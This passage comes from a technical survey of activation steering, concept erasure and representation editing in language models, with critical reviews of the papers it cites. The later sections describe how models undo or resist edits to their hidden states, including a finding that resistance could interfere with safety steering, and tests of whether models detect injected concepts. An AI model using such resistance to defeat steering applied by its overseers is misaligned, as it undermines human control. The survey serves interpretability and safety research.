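with a penalty for every violation. The aim is the same as in ROME, a large effect in the intended context and a small one elsewhere, but Barry specified both contexts with examples. Minimising the sum of absolute values sets most entries of u to zero, so the method also selects the columns.

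| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Barry's, with Astra's v | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Barry's, with v from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

An eighth of the weight changes gave about the same result, and Barry reports that a steering vector has the same effect. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, ZhiW et al. (2026) argue that the edit is activation steering, not a new way of programming weights. The algebra supports this. The edit worked even better when they trained u and kept v fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better v than Qwen's real answers did. In Barry's table, Astra's texts lead by only about 4 points on the mathematics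 tests and do slightly worse than Qwen's answers on IFEval.

The edit is good evidence that looping is steerable, but it didn't teach Qwen mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long-form thinking mode off, the default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that Astra had only one attempt for each budget of forward passes. The MATH-500 score was 14.1% with 25 passes instead of 50, so a second attempt with 50 might have gone quite differently.

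### Erasing a concept

Astra's edit with α = 1 on every column removes one direction from a layer's output. Concept erasure applies the same idea to the hidden state and aims to make a concept unreadable there. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes concept erasure from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model rather than an attribute from its representations.

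The simplest method is to project out a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Bolukbasi and colleagues used this in 2016 to remove a gender direction from word vectors, but a concept may still be readable from other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats the process on what remains until classification fails. This can remove many dimensions, along with information unrelated to the concept.

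LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), replaces the repetition with a formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance of all the hidden states. If Σ is invertible, the edit is

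h′ = h − (u·(h − μ))δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Contrastive activation addition would use δ as its steering vector. The vector u has the same form as in ROME, with δ in place of the key and Σ in place of C. In both methods, u minimises the average squared strength of the edit, subject to a condition that guarantees the intended effect.

Suppose the two values are equally common, δ is (2, 0), and Σ has variances of 3 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Then u is (0.5, −0.5). For a state at (3, 1) relative to the overall average, the strength is 1, so LEACE moves it to (1, 1). Projecting out the first coordinate would move it to (0, 1). Both methods make the averages for the two values equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for LEACE and 3 for the projection. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that is related to the second.

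Steering adds the same vector, αδ, to every hidden state. This shifts the states with and without the concept by the same amount, so a linear probe can separate the two groups as well as before once its threshold is adjusted. Erasure makes the two groups' averages equal, so a linear probe can no longer separate them.

The guarantee covers linear probes on data like those used to compute the edit, but later layers can also use non-linear information. Suppose states with one value of the concept all lie at distance 1 from μ, states with the other value all lie at distance 3, and both groups are centred on μ. No linear classifier can separate the groups, but an MLP can easily do so by computing each state's distance from μ. Attention can also copy the concept from another token position, or a later layer can recompute it. Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer in turn to counter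 this recovery, but non-linear traces remain.

Erasure may also fail to change behaviour if the behaviour doesn't depend on the direction a probe can read, a possibility that the refusal experiment of Galeone and colleagues raised. Removing a signal may also have less effect than reversing it, since Astra's edits became more effective as α rose above 1. Successful erasure is therefore strong evidence about what a linear probe can read, but much weaker evidence about what the model will do.

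Unlearning has a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### Learning the edit

Representation finetuning trains an edit to the hidden state for a particular task while the model's own weights stay frozen. Its main version is LoReFT, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in *ReFT* (2024), a year before they published AxBench:

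h′ = h + Aᵀ(Mh + c − Ah)

The matrix A picks out an r-dimensional subspace, as in distributed alignment search, and Ah is the hidden state's current position in it. The edit moves the state to the position Mh + c in that subspace. LoReFT learns A, M and c during training. It computes the new position from the current hidden state, whereas an interchange intervention takes it from another prompt.

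With r = 1, A is a single direction v and M is a single row m, so the edit adds v with strength (m − v)·h + c. This is a rank-one edit plus a constant steering vector. If m is zero, the edit sets the coordinate along v to c. For c = 2, a state whose coordinate is 0.3 moves by 1.7 and a state already at 2 doesn't move, whereas additive steering moves both by the same amount.

LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a finetuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights. It did better than LoRA on commonsense questions but worse on arithmetic. Wu and colleagues applied the edits only to prompt tokens, and suggest that the effect weakens over a long calculation. These results show that a hidden state can be much more plastic under a trained edit than under a fixed vector, although training for a task also makes it harder to say what the edit represents.

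### One framework for weights and activations

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write all of these interventions as changes to a linear layer with input x:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

Here b is the layer's bias, a constant vector that it adds to every output, and m₁ and m₂ set the strengths. A steering vector changes only b, so it has the same effect on every input. LoRA changes only W, by a matrix of rank r, which amounts to adding r vectors whose strengths depend on the input. Local finetuning can change every entry of W and b in the chosen layer.

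To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues pair each prompt with an answer that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P⁺ and P⁻, then

preference = ln(P⁺ / P⁻)

utility = ln((P⁺ + P⁻) / (1 − P⁺ − P⁻))

Preference measures which answer the model favours, and utility is meant to measure whether it can still do the task. Suppose P⁺ is 0.03 and P⁻ is 0.01, so preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.20 and utility drops to −4.60. The model now favours the desired answer more strongly over the alternative, but is less than a third as likely to give it.

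Finetuning, LoRA and steering vectors gave similar curves when their strength m was varied on one Gemma and one Qwen model, using tests of psychopathy and power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, stayed close to its maximum only in a narrow range, and fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction. Finetuning and LoRA, which change weights, therefore show the same kind of trade-off between control and quality as steering.

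Xu and colleagues explain the curves by distance from the activation manifold, the region that hidden states occupy on ordinary inputs. They multiply the effect of steering by a validity factor, which for positive m is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

D(m) is 1 when m equals m₊, where the push supposedly meets the manifold, and falls as m moves away. L₊ and p₊ control how quickly it falls, and negative strengths have their own three parameters. The model of preference is (αm + β)D(m) + b, where b is now a constant offset. The model of utility is βD(m) + b, with separately fitted constants. It omits the αm term because the steering direction is supposed to have little direct effect on utility.

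The curves fit very well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, enough to fit many smooth curves that rise and level off. The fits also do not measure how far hidden states are from the manifold, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

The utility measure is also flawed because it counts only the two prepared answers, so a model that switches to a different but equally good restaurant review appears to lose utility. Xu and colleagues also collected judged answers, which are more informative. They compared ordinary supervised finetuning with SPLIT, their training objective, which keeps both prepared answers likely while pushing preference above a chosen margin. The table gives the overall AxBench score on a scale from 0 to 2.

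| What training changes | Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | Gemma 2 9B, SPLIT | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen 2.5 7B, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one layer | 1.45 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Steering vector | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

A difference-of-means vector, which requires no training, scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, compared with about 0.5 without any intervention. With the same training objective, a single constant vector did at least as well as LoRA on Qwen and about as well on Gemma. How researchers obtain a steering vector can therefore matter more than whether they edit weights or activations. Ten concepts are too few to rank methods that differ by a few hundredths, but the gap between trained vectors and differences of means is large on both models.

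These are all attributes that an answer can show throughout, such as a topic or a tone, so a constant steering vector suits them. Xu and colleagues left complex multi-turn reasoning largely unexplored. An input-dependent strength should be more useful when an edit has to apply in some contexts and not others, such as making a model place the Colosseum in Paris while leaving the Pantheon in Rome. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as more specific than LoRA in their comparison of adaptation methods, though they find mixed evidence on LoRA's specificity. Their rating may hold for many published uses, but a constant vector is the same for both landmarks. Someone has to decide when to add it, or it must have no effect on the later layers where it doesn't belong.

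## Does steerability change during training and within a conversation?

Nearly all the measurements so far come from finished models and short prompts. But the same steering vector could start or stop working as training changes the weights that produce and use a hidden state, or as a conversation adds to the text that precedes a token.

### When steering starts to work

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter model Crystal through its training. They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the weights, every 15,000 steps and briefly finetuned each one on dialogue so that it could hold a conversation. For each of six emotions, they wrote pairs of short scenarios, one fitting that emotion and one fitting another, and took the difference between the two hidden states at the last token. Their steering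 vector was the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. They added this vector to the top ten layers with a strength of 40. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the replies, with a steered reply from the finished chat model as the reference for a rating of 10.

Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could write angry text on request well before anyone could steer it towards anger, so a model that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily steerable towards it.

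She and colleagues attribute the differences between emotions to linear separability. Before 48% of training, the anger vector's similarity to new hidden states looked like noise, and after 68% the vector aligned strongly with them in the upper layers. Emotions that became steerable earlier also formed clearer clusters. This fits the correlations between separation and steerability in finished models, but it doesn't explain why anger separates before sadness. The test prompt may also matter, because the paper's sample replies seem to answer an insult, which invites anger more than surprise or disgust.

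The fixed strength is a bigger problem. A principal component has length 1 by convention, so every push had a length of 40. If the typical length of the hidden states changes during training, the same push could ruin the text at one checkpoint and do nothing at another. She and colleagues noticed the best strength was about 10 for the Crystal models and about 3 for another model, Amber, but did not investigate why.

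### A much earlier date

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoid this problem by scaling the push to the model they steer:

h′ = h + cμv/‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, so c = 0.5 means adding a vector half as long as a typical hidden state. They studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. At each checkpoint, the model continued texts about a character called Alex, whom the prompt described as having the trait or its opposite. A judge model selected the coherent passages in which Alex fit the description, and the steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the trait and for its opposite.

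The first usable vectors appeared 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable even at the end. The true starting points could be earlier, because this method can't produce a vector until the model writes coherent text. In a second model, Apertus 8B, the vectors worked at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

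Both studies found that some traits become steerable earlier than others, but the dates they report are far apart. They used different models, traits, vectors and layers, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of these differences. They may also have defined successful steering differently. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared types of prompt, their standard evil vector raised the evil score by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, from a baseline of 1.5. That increase is statistically clear, but someone looking for a sharp rise on a ten-point scale might miss it. The late date for anger in Crystal is therefore weak evidence that steerability in general emerges late. Running both methods on the same checkpoints would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

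The early vectors could steer the fully post-trained chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The traits also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the passages behind the evil vector and indirectness becoming less common in the sycophantic passages. A score for "evil" therefore measures slightly different things at different checkpoints.

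Later training can also make a model harder to steer. Vectors from pretraining had less effect on impoliteness after supervised finetuning on example answers. Their effect on evil and sycophancy fell mainly after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to choose preferred answers over rejected ones. In Apertus, vectors for evil taken at most points in pretraining had almost no effect on the chat model.

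### Do larger models steer more easily?

Billa compared five Pythia models on 23 controlled concept families. The number of families that Billa calls steerable rose from 5 to 9 between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. However, "steerable" here means that linear accuracy, the main part of the Linear Accessibility Profile, exceeded 0.1 at some layer. It is a prediction about steering, and the measured effects follow a different pattern:

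| Parameters | Families with linear accuracy above 0.1 | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The smallest model is clearly the hardest to steer, but the second smallest responds as strongly as the largest. Linear accuracy also requires the model to have learned the answer, so the rising count may mostly reflect how many answers the models have learned. Linear accuracy does seem to predict steering effect better in larger models. The rank correlation between the two is 0.42 in the smallest model and 0.86 in the two largest.

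### Kannan's study of representation plasticity

Kannan (2024), in *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models*, asks whether finetuning has critical periods in which steering works especially well. Kannan finetuned GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on 4,000 trivia questions for 12,000 iterations. At nine points, 1,200 iterations apart, Kannan subtracted the mean final hidden state on dishonesty prompts from the mean on honesty prompts. The resulting vector x then entered the training loss:

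h′ = h + αx

L = L₀ + α(L₁ − L₀)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, and L₁ is the loss when the output matrix receives h′ instead of h. The score is the average similarity between the model's answers and the expected answers on 100 questions. Answers that amount to "I don't know" get the full score.

| Intervention | Iteration | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.202 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.366 | 0.173 |
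| 2 | 2,400 | 0.422 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 0.466 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 0.217 | 0.237 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.353 | 0.246 |
| 6 | 7,200 | 0.213 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 8,400 | 0.372 | 0.248 |
| 8 | 9,600 | 0.579 | 0.352 |
| 9 | 10,800 | 0.393 | 0.285 |

In both models, the eighth intervention scored highest and the third scored second highest. If the rankings were random, two models would share the same top two only once in 36 cases, so this agreement is the best evidence for critical periods. But both models trained on the same questions, so something about the data at those points could have produced the same peaks.

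The design also can't show how readily a hidden state responds to an edit. No layers come after the final hidden state, and the output matrix W turns h′ into Wh + αWx, so the vector adds the same amounts to the logits whatever the input. Its influence on behaviour comes through training, and may be the reverse of what Kannan intended. The loss L equals (1 − α)L₀ + αL₁, so with α between 0 and 1, training partly rewards correct predictions with the vector present. Suppose the best prediction needs a value of 5 along x and the vector supplies 1. To minimise L₁, the model should learn to produce 4, cancelling the honesty vector's contribution. Kannan describes no steering during the evaluation, so the value would then stay at 4 rather than 5.

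The score also doesn't clearly measure honesty. The code that Kannan prints for recognising "I don't know" answers joins 14 search patterns with commas instead of a symbol meaning "or". Almost no answer could match, because it would have to contain all 14 phrases in order, separated by commas, and a typing error makes the second pattern a line break followed by "ot aware". If Kannan ran this code, honest admissions of ignorance got no special credit, and the score measured only similarity to the expected answer.

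The statistics are also weaker than Kannan suggests. Kannan misreads a Shapiro–Wilk test (p = 0.403) as showing that the results are not normally distributed. A p-value that high gives no good reason to reject normality. The mistake does little harm, because the tests Kannan chose instead also work on normal data. The comparisons between interventions matter more. There are 36 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings, requires p below about 0.0014. No pair meets that threshold for GPT-2 Medium, where the smallest value is 0.0117. For GPT-2 Small, only four pairs do, with the third and eighth interventions each beating both the fourth and the sixth.

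Kannan also reports no repeat runs with different random seeds and doesn't specify how long the altered loss was applied. The study is therefore very weak evidence for critical periods. Steering saved checkpoints at inference, with a steering vector scaled to their hidden states, tests the idea much more directly.

### Examples that rearrange hidden states

A prompt can reorganise hidden states while the weights stay fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" to the points of a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over it. (Wurgaft and colleagues later steered a model on a grid of this kind.) They measured how well the hidden states matched the grid with the Dirichlet energy:

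E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. The energy fell as the walk got longer. Shortly after it reached its minimum, the model rapidly got better at naming a valid next word.

Meanings from pretraining can persist when the context gives familiar words a new structure. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week around a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekly loop still occupied the two directions of greatest variation in the model's representations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order, so the directions with the most variation did not determine its answers. An experimenter who steered along the usual weekly loop in that context could easily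 misjudge how editable the model's representation of "the next day" was.

Having a new representation also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models often encode meanings defined in the prompt but struggle to use them in later tasks. This is another example of the gap between decoding a state from a model and the model using that state, but here the prompt creates the state rather than an experimenter.

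### How context changes the effect of a push

Even if a vector keeps its meaning, its effect on behaviour depends on what the model was already inclined to do. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this by combining steering with long prompts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers from a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and added a contrastive vector at different strengths. They treat both as changing the model's belief in the persona, where steering changes the prior odds and the examples supply evidence. In simplified form,

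log-odds of the persona's answer = b + aα + kN^β

where α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b, a, k and β are fitted constants. β is below 1, so each further example adds less. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas.

The number of examples in the context therefore affects how plastic a model looks when an experimenter measures probabilities. Suppose a push adds 2 to the log-odds. If the log-odds start at −6 because the context has few examples, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.018. If they start at −1 because it has more examples, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The slope of the log-odds is the same in both contexts.

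### When a direction reverses

In this additive formula, context never changes the direction of a push. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it did.

The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B and yes/no questions. A linear classifier learned to tell true answers from false ones, using the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". The margin is the classifier's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. It becomes negative when the hidden states of false answers look more "factual" overall than those of true answers.

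The simplest way to turn the margin negative was to tell the model that today is opposite day and show it two reversed answers. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The classifier might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find a direction that marks true answers whether or not the model is reversing them.

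The new direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Other sources wrote both conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma. Margins stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, while it still answered 95% of the general questions correctly.

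The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When it took both sides of a scripted argument about whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories changed the margins much less, even one about a language model becoming conscious. The margin partly recovered after an extra exchange in which the model criticised its statements about chakras. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed weaker reversals and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because small models make less use of a long context.

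The steering test used a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding this direction on an empty prompt made the model answer "Yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model answer "No" more often. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was similar to that on the empty prompt. Two conversations are too few to estimate how common reversals are, but the chakra result shows that a positive steerability score on a short prompt doesn't guarantee a positive score later in a conversation.

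One possible explanation is that the vector kept its meaning. If it represents "this claim is true" and the model is playing someone who denies true claims, strengthening it could well produce more "No" answers. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this. Testing it would require checking what else the steering changed, for example whether the model's explanations began to treat the claim as true.

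### What a prompt does to hidden states

How far a steering vector carries over between prompts should depend on how the prompts transform the hidden states. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured this transformation in three language models and three vision-language models. For example, they gave a model 1,920 short stories, once with a question about the topic and once with a question about the emotion. For each layer, they then looked for a single map that turns every story's hidden state under the first question into its state under the second. They tried five kinds of map, each more flexible than the last:

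1. A translation adds the same vector to every state.
2. A rigid map can also rotate or reflect all the states and scale them by one factor.
3. An axis-scaled map can stretch each direction by a different amount after the rotation.
4. An affine map applies any matrix and then adds a vector.
5. A non-linear map, here a small neural network, can also bend the space.

Translation explained the largest share of the change on new stories and images, which helps explain why additive steering often works. But both add the same vector to every state, so neither can regroup the stories by emotion if the first question had grouped them by topic. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, translation already moved the model's answers towards the second question. The affine map was the first to nearly recover the grouping as well, and it improved the answers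 further, while the non-linear map added less.

These results suggest when a steering vector should carry over from one prompt to another. If a change of prompt takes h to Mh + b, and the same map holds for steered states, then it takes h + αv to Mh + b + αMv, so the equivalent steering vector under the new prompt is Mv. With a pure translation, M is the identity matrix and v carries over unchanged. If M rotates v by 90°, the original vector points in an unrelated direction, and if M turns v into −v, the original vector steers in the opposite direction. Fitting M between an empty prompt and the chakra conversation, and steering with Mv, would test whether this explains the reversal. But the evidence for affine maps comes only from single instructions, and a long conversation may need a more complicated map.

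### What one context can tell us

A plasticity score from one prompt can therefore mislead about other contexts in two ways. The same intervention may have a larger or smaller effect there because the model starts from different odds, or it may have the opposite effect. Measuring effects as logit differences helps with the first problem but not the second, and averaging over contexts can hide a reversal completely.

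It would be better to measure the slope at several points in several conversations, including some in which the model has taken on an unusual role, and to report its range and how often it is negative. A vector meant to keep a model truthful matters most in a conversation like the one about chakras, and a test on an empty prompt would have given the wrong sign for that conversation.

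## Do models undo or resist changes to their hidden states?

An edit can change a hidden state exactly as intended and still barely affect the answer, because later layers counteract the edit. An edit can also change the first few sentences of a reply before the model returns to the original question. Researchers have mostly studied the first effect by removing parts of a network, and the second by steering models off topic.

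### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of how much a layer matters. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and the later layers are recomputed. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose any information they used from the original output.

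This happened because later layers compensated, an effect called self-repair. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

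self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

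Part of the repair needs no response from any head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length, and removing a head tends to shorten the stream. If S′ is the new factor,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, although every later component does what it did before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

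### Backup or counterweight?

The word "repair" suggests that a backup switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the removed signal, so removing the signal just releases the opposition. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons with a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is a full swap. The contribution of a later neuron or direction r to the verdict followed a straight line:

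E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. With own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the contribution is −1.5 in the normal run, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2.5 at λ = −1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the doses in between well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). An experimenter who saw only the last two values might think a backup had switched on, but a backup's contribution would stay flat until some threshold. Of 81 directions tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among other directions.

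If added vectors meet the same kind of opposition, counterweights would cancel a fixed share of each vector's effect. Suppose a vector would raise a logit by 2 on its own and counterweights cancel 30% of that. The net increase is 1.4, and doubling the vector's strength makes it 2.8. The slope of behaviour against steering strength already includes this loss, so the hidden state looks less steerable. An activation plateau differs because it cancels small changes almost completely and large ones much less. Ahmad and colleagues found that the counterweights' response levels off beyond a full swap, so very strong steering might also exceed what counterweights can cancel.

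A model's compensation for an edit seems to depend on what the edit removes as well as its size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a vision model by comparing the removal of a block with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed.

### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how complete the repair is in models of different sizes. Their prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Some attention heads retrieve the name, and others, called copy-suppression heads, partly suppress it. Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads and split the result exactly:

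H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost, and H is the loss that reaches the output. The three kinds of repair are R, the suppression released; B, the net response of all other heads and MLPs; and N, the effect of normalisation. With ten heads removed in GPT-2 XL, they restored 0.97 logits in total, including 0.51 from B and 0.32 from R.

They then compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss and ended about 0.05 above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output. The small model normally applies about 1.1 logits of suppression and the large one only 0.2, so the large model has much less suppression to remove. The other heads in the large model also compensated for less of the loss. The trend held in a second model family, OPT, but the evidence comes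 from only one task. Still, removing heads that contribute equally can look harmless in one model and serious in another.

An edit can also fail because the information has already moved to other token positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted input tokens. At the start of a 10-layer model, patching a corrupted position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as patching a clean one. By layers 3–4, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and patching corrupted ones had almost none. Similarly, an experimenter who edits the hidden state at "Colosseum" after attention has copied the landmark to "in" could change that state completely without changing the answer.

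### Recovering in the middle of a reply

Self-repair takes place within one pass through the layers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery over a whole reply. They gave five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 requests for explanations while adding a sparse-autoencoder direction for an unrelated concept at every generated token. In one case, a direction for body positions made Llama 3.3 70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, with the steering still on, gave a much better explanation, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law in optics.

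They call such recovery endogenous steering resistance (ESR). A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the reply explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steering topic. The probability example went from 0 to 75. The ESR rate is the share of all steered replies that start again and score higher on the last attempt than on the first. McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each direction so that first attempts averaged 30, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and very strong steering makes the text incoherent.

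Llama 3.3 70B had an ESR rate of 3.8%, while the four smaller models stayed below 1%. In 7,892 trials without steering, no reply started again. Contrastive vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't limited to autoencoder directions. Only one large model was tested, so the difference between models could be due to size, architecture or training. The rates also leave out replies that drift back to the question without an explicit correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried using a judge to find those cases, but it gave its top examples an average score of 8.2, compared with 3.3 from human raters, so they didn't use it for measurements.

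### What triggers the recovery?

A model could start again because it detects the disturbance in its hidden states, or just because its previous sentences are off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues copied the openings of steered replies into runs without steering. The unsteered model started again in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Under steering, the figures were 2–3% and about 50%. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

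The text explains less of what happens after the restart. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no helpful opening and 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering. Text following the model's own correction scored 54.5, although the on-topic opening was as long as that text. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement. However, they took the 447 corrections from ESR episodes, which by definition improved, so this selection probably inflates the 54.5. Generating several new continuations from each correction phrase, and keeping the failures, would give a fairer comparison.

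Better evidence for an internal contribution comes from setting 26 autoencoder features to zero during steering. These features distinguish answers matched to their questions from shuffled ones. Zeroing them made restarts less common, while zeroing random features did not.

| Llama 3.3 70B under steering | Replies that start again | Replies that start again and improve |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
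| 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Prompt says to stop and get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

About half of the features are more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones, so as a group they don't cleanly detect off-topic text. They could also be responding to the text rather than to the added vector.

As the table shows, prompting greatly increased the number of attempts at recovery, but not the share that succeeded. After McKenzie and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction, it also started again more often under steering, but was no more likely to improve when it did. They did not steer the model during training, and doing so might have taught it to recover more effectively.

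They see two implications for safety. Resistance could protect a model from someone who manipulates its activations, and a simple prompt might strengthen that protection. It could also interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, since resistance isn't limited to harmful steering. At 3.8%, both effects are small. The danger to useful steering may be smaller still, because a vector for honesty needn't produce the obviously irrelevant text that triggers a restart, but this is untested, since the experiments used only irrelevant concepts.

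### Can a model detect an injected concept?

A model that could detect edits to its hidden states might resist them before they affected its writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the usual test. The experimenter adds a steering vector for a concept such as "bread", then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Runs without an injection show how often the model falsely reports one. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best and sometimes named the concept correctly, but Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable.

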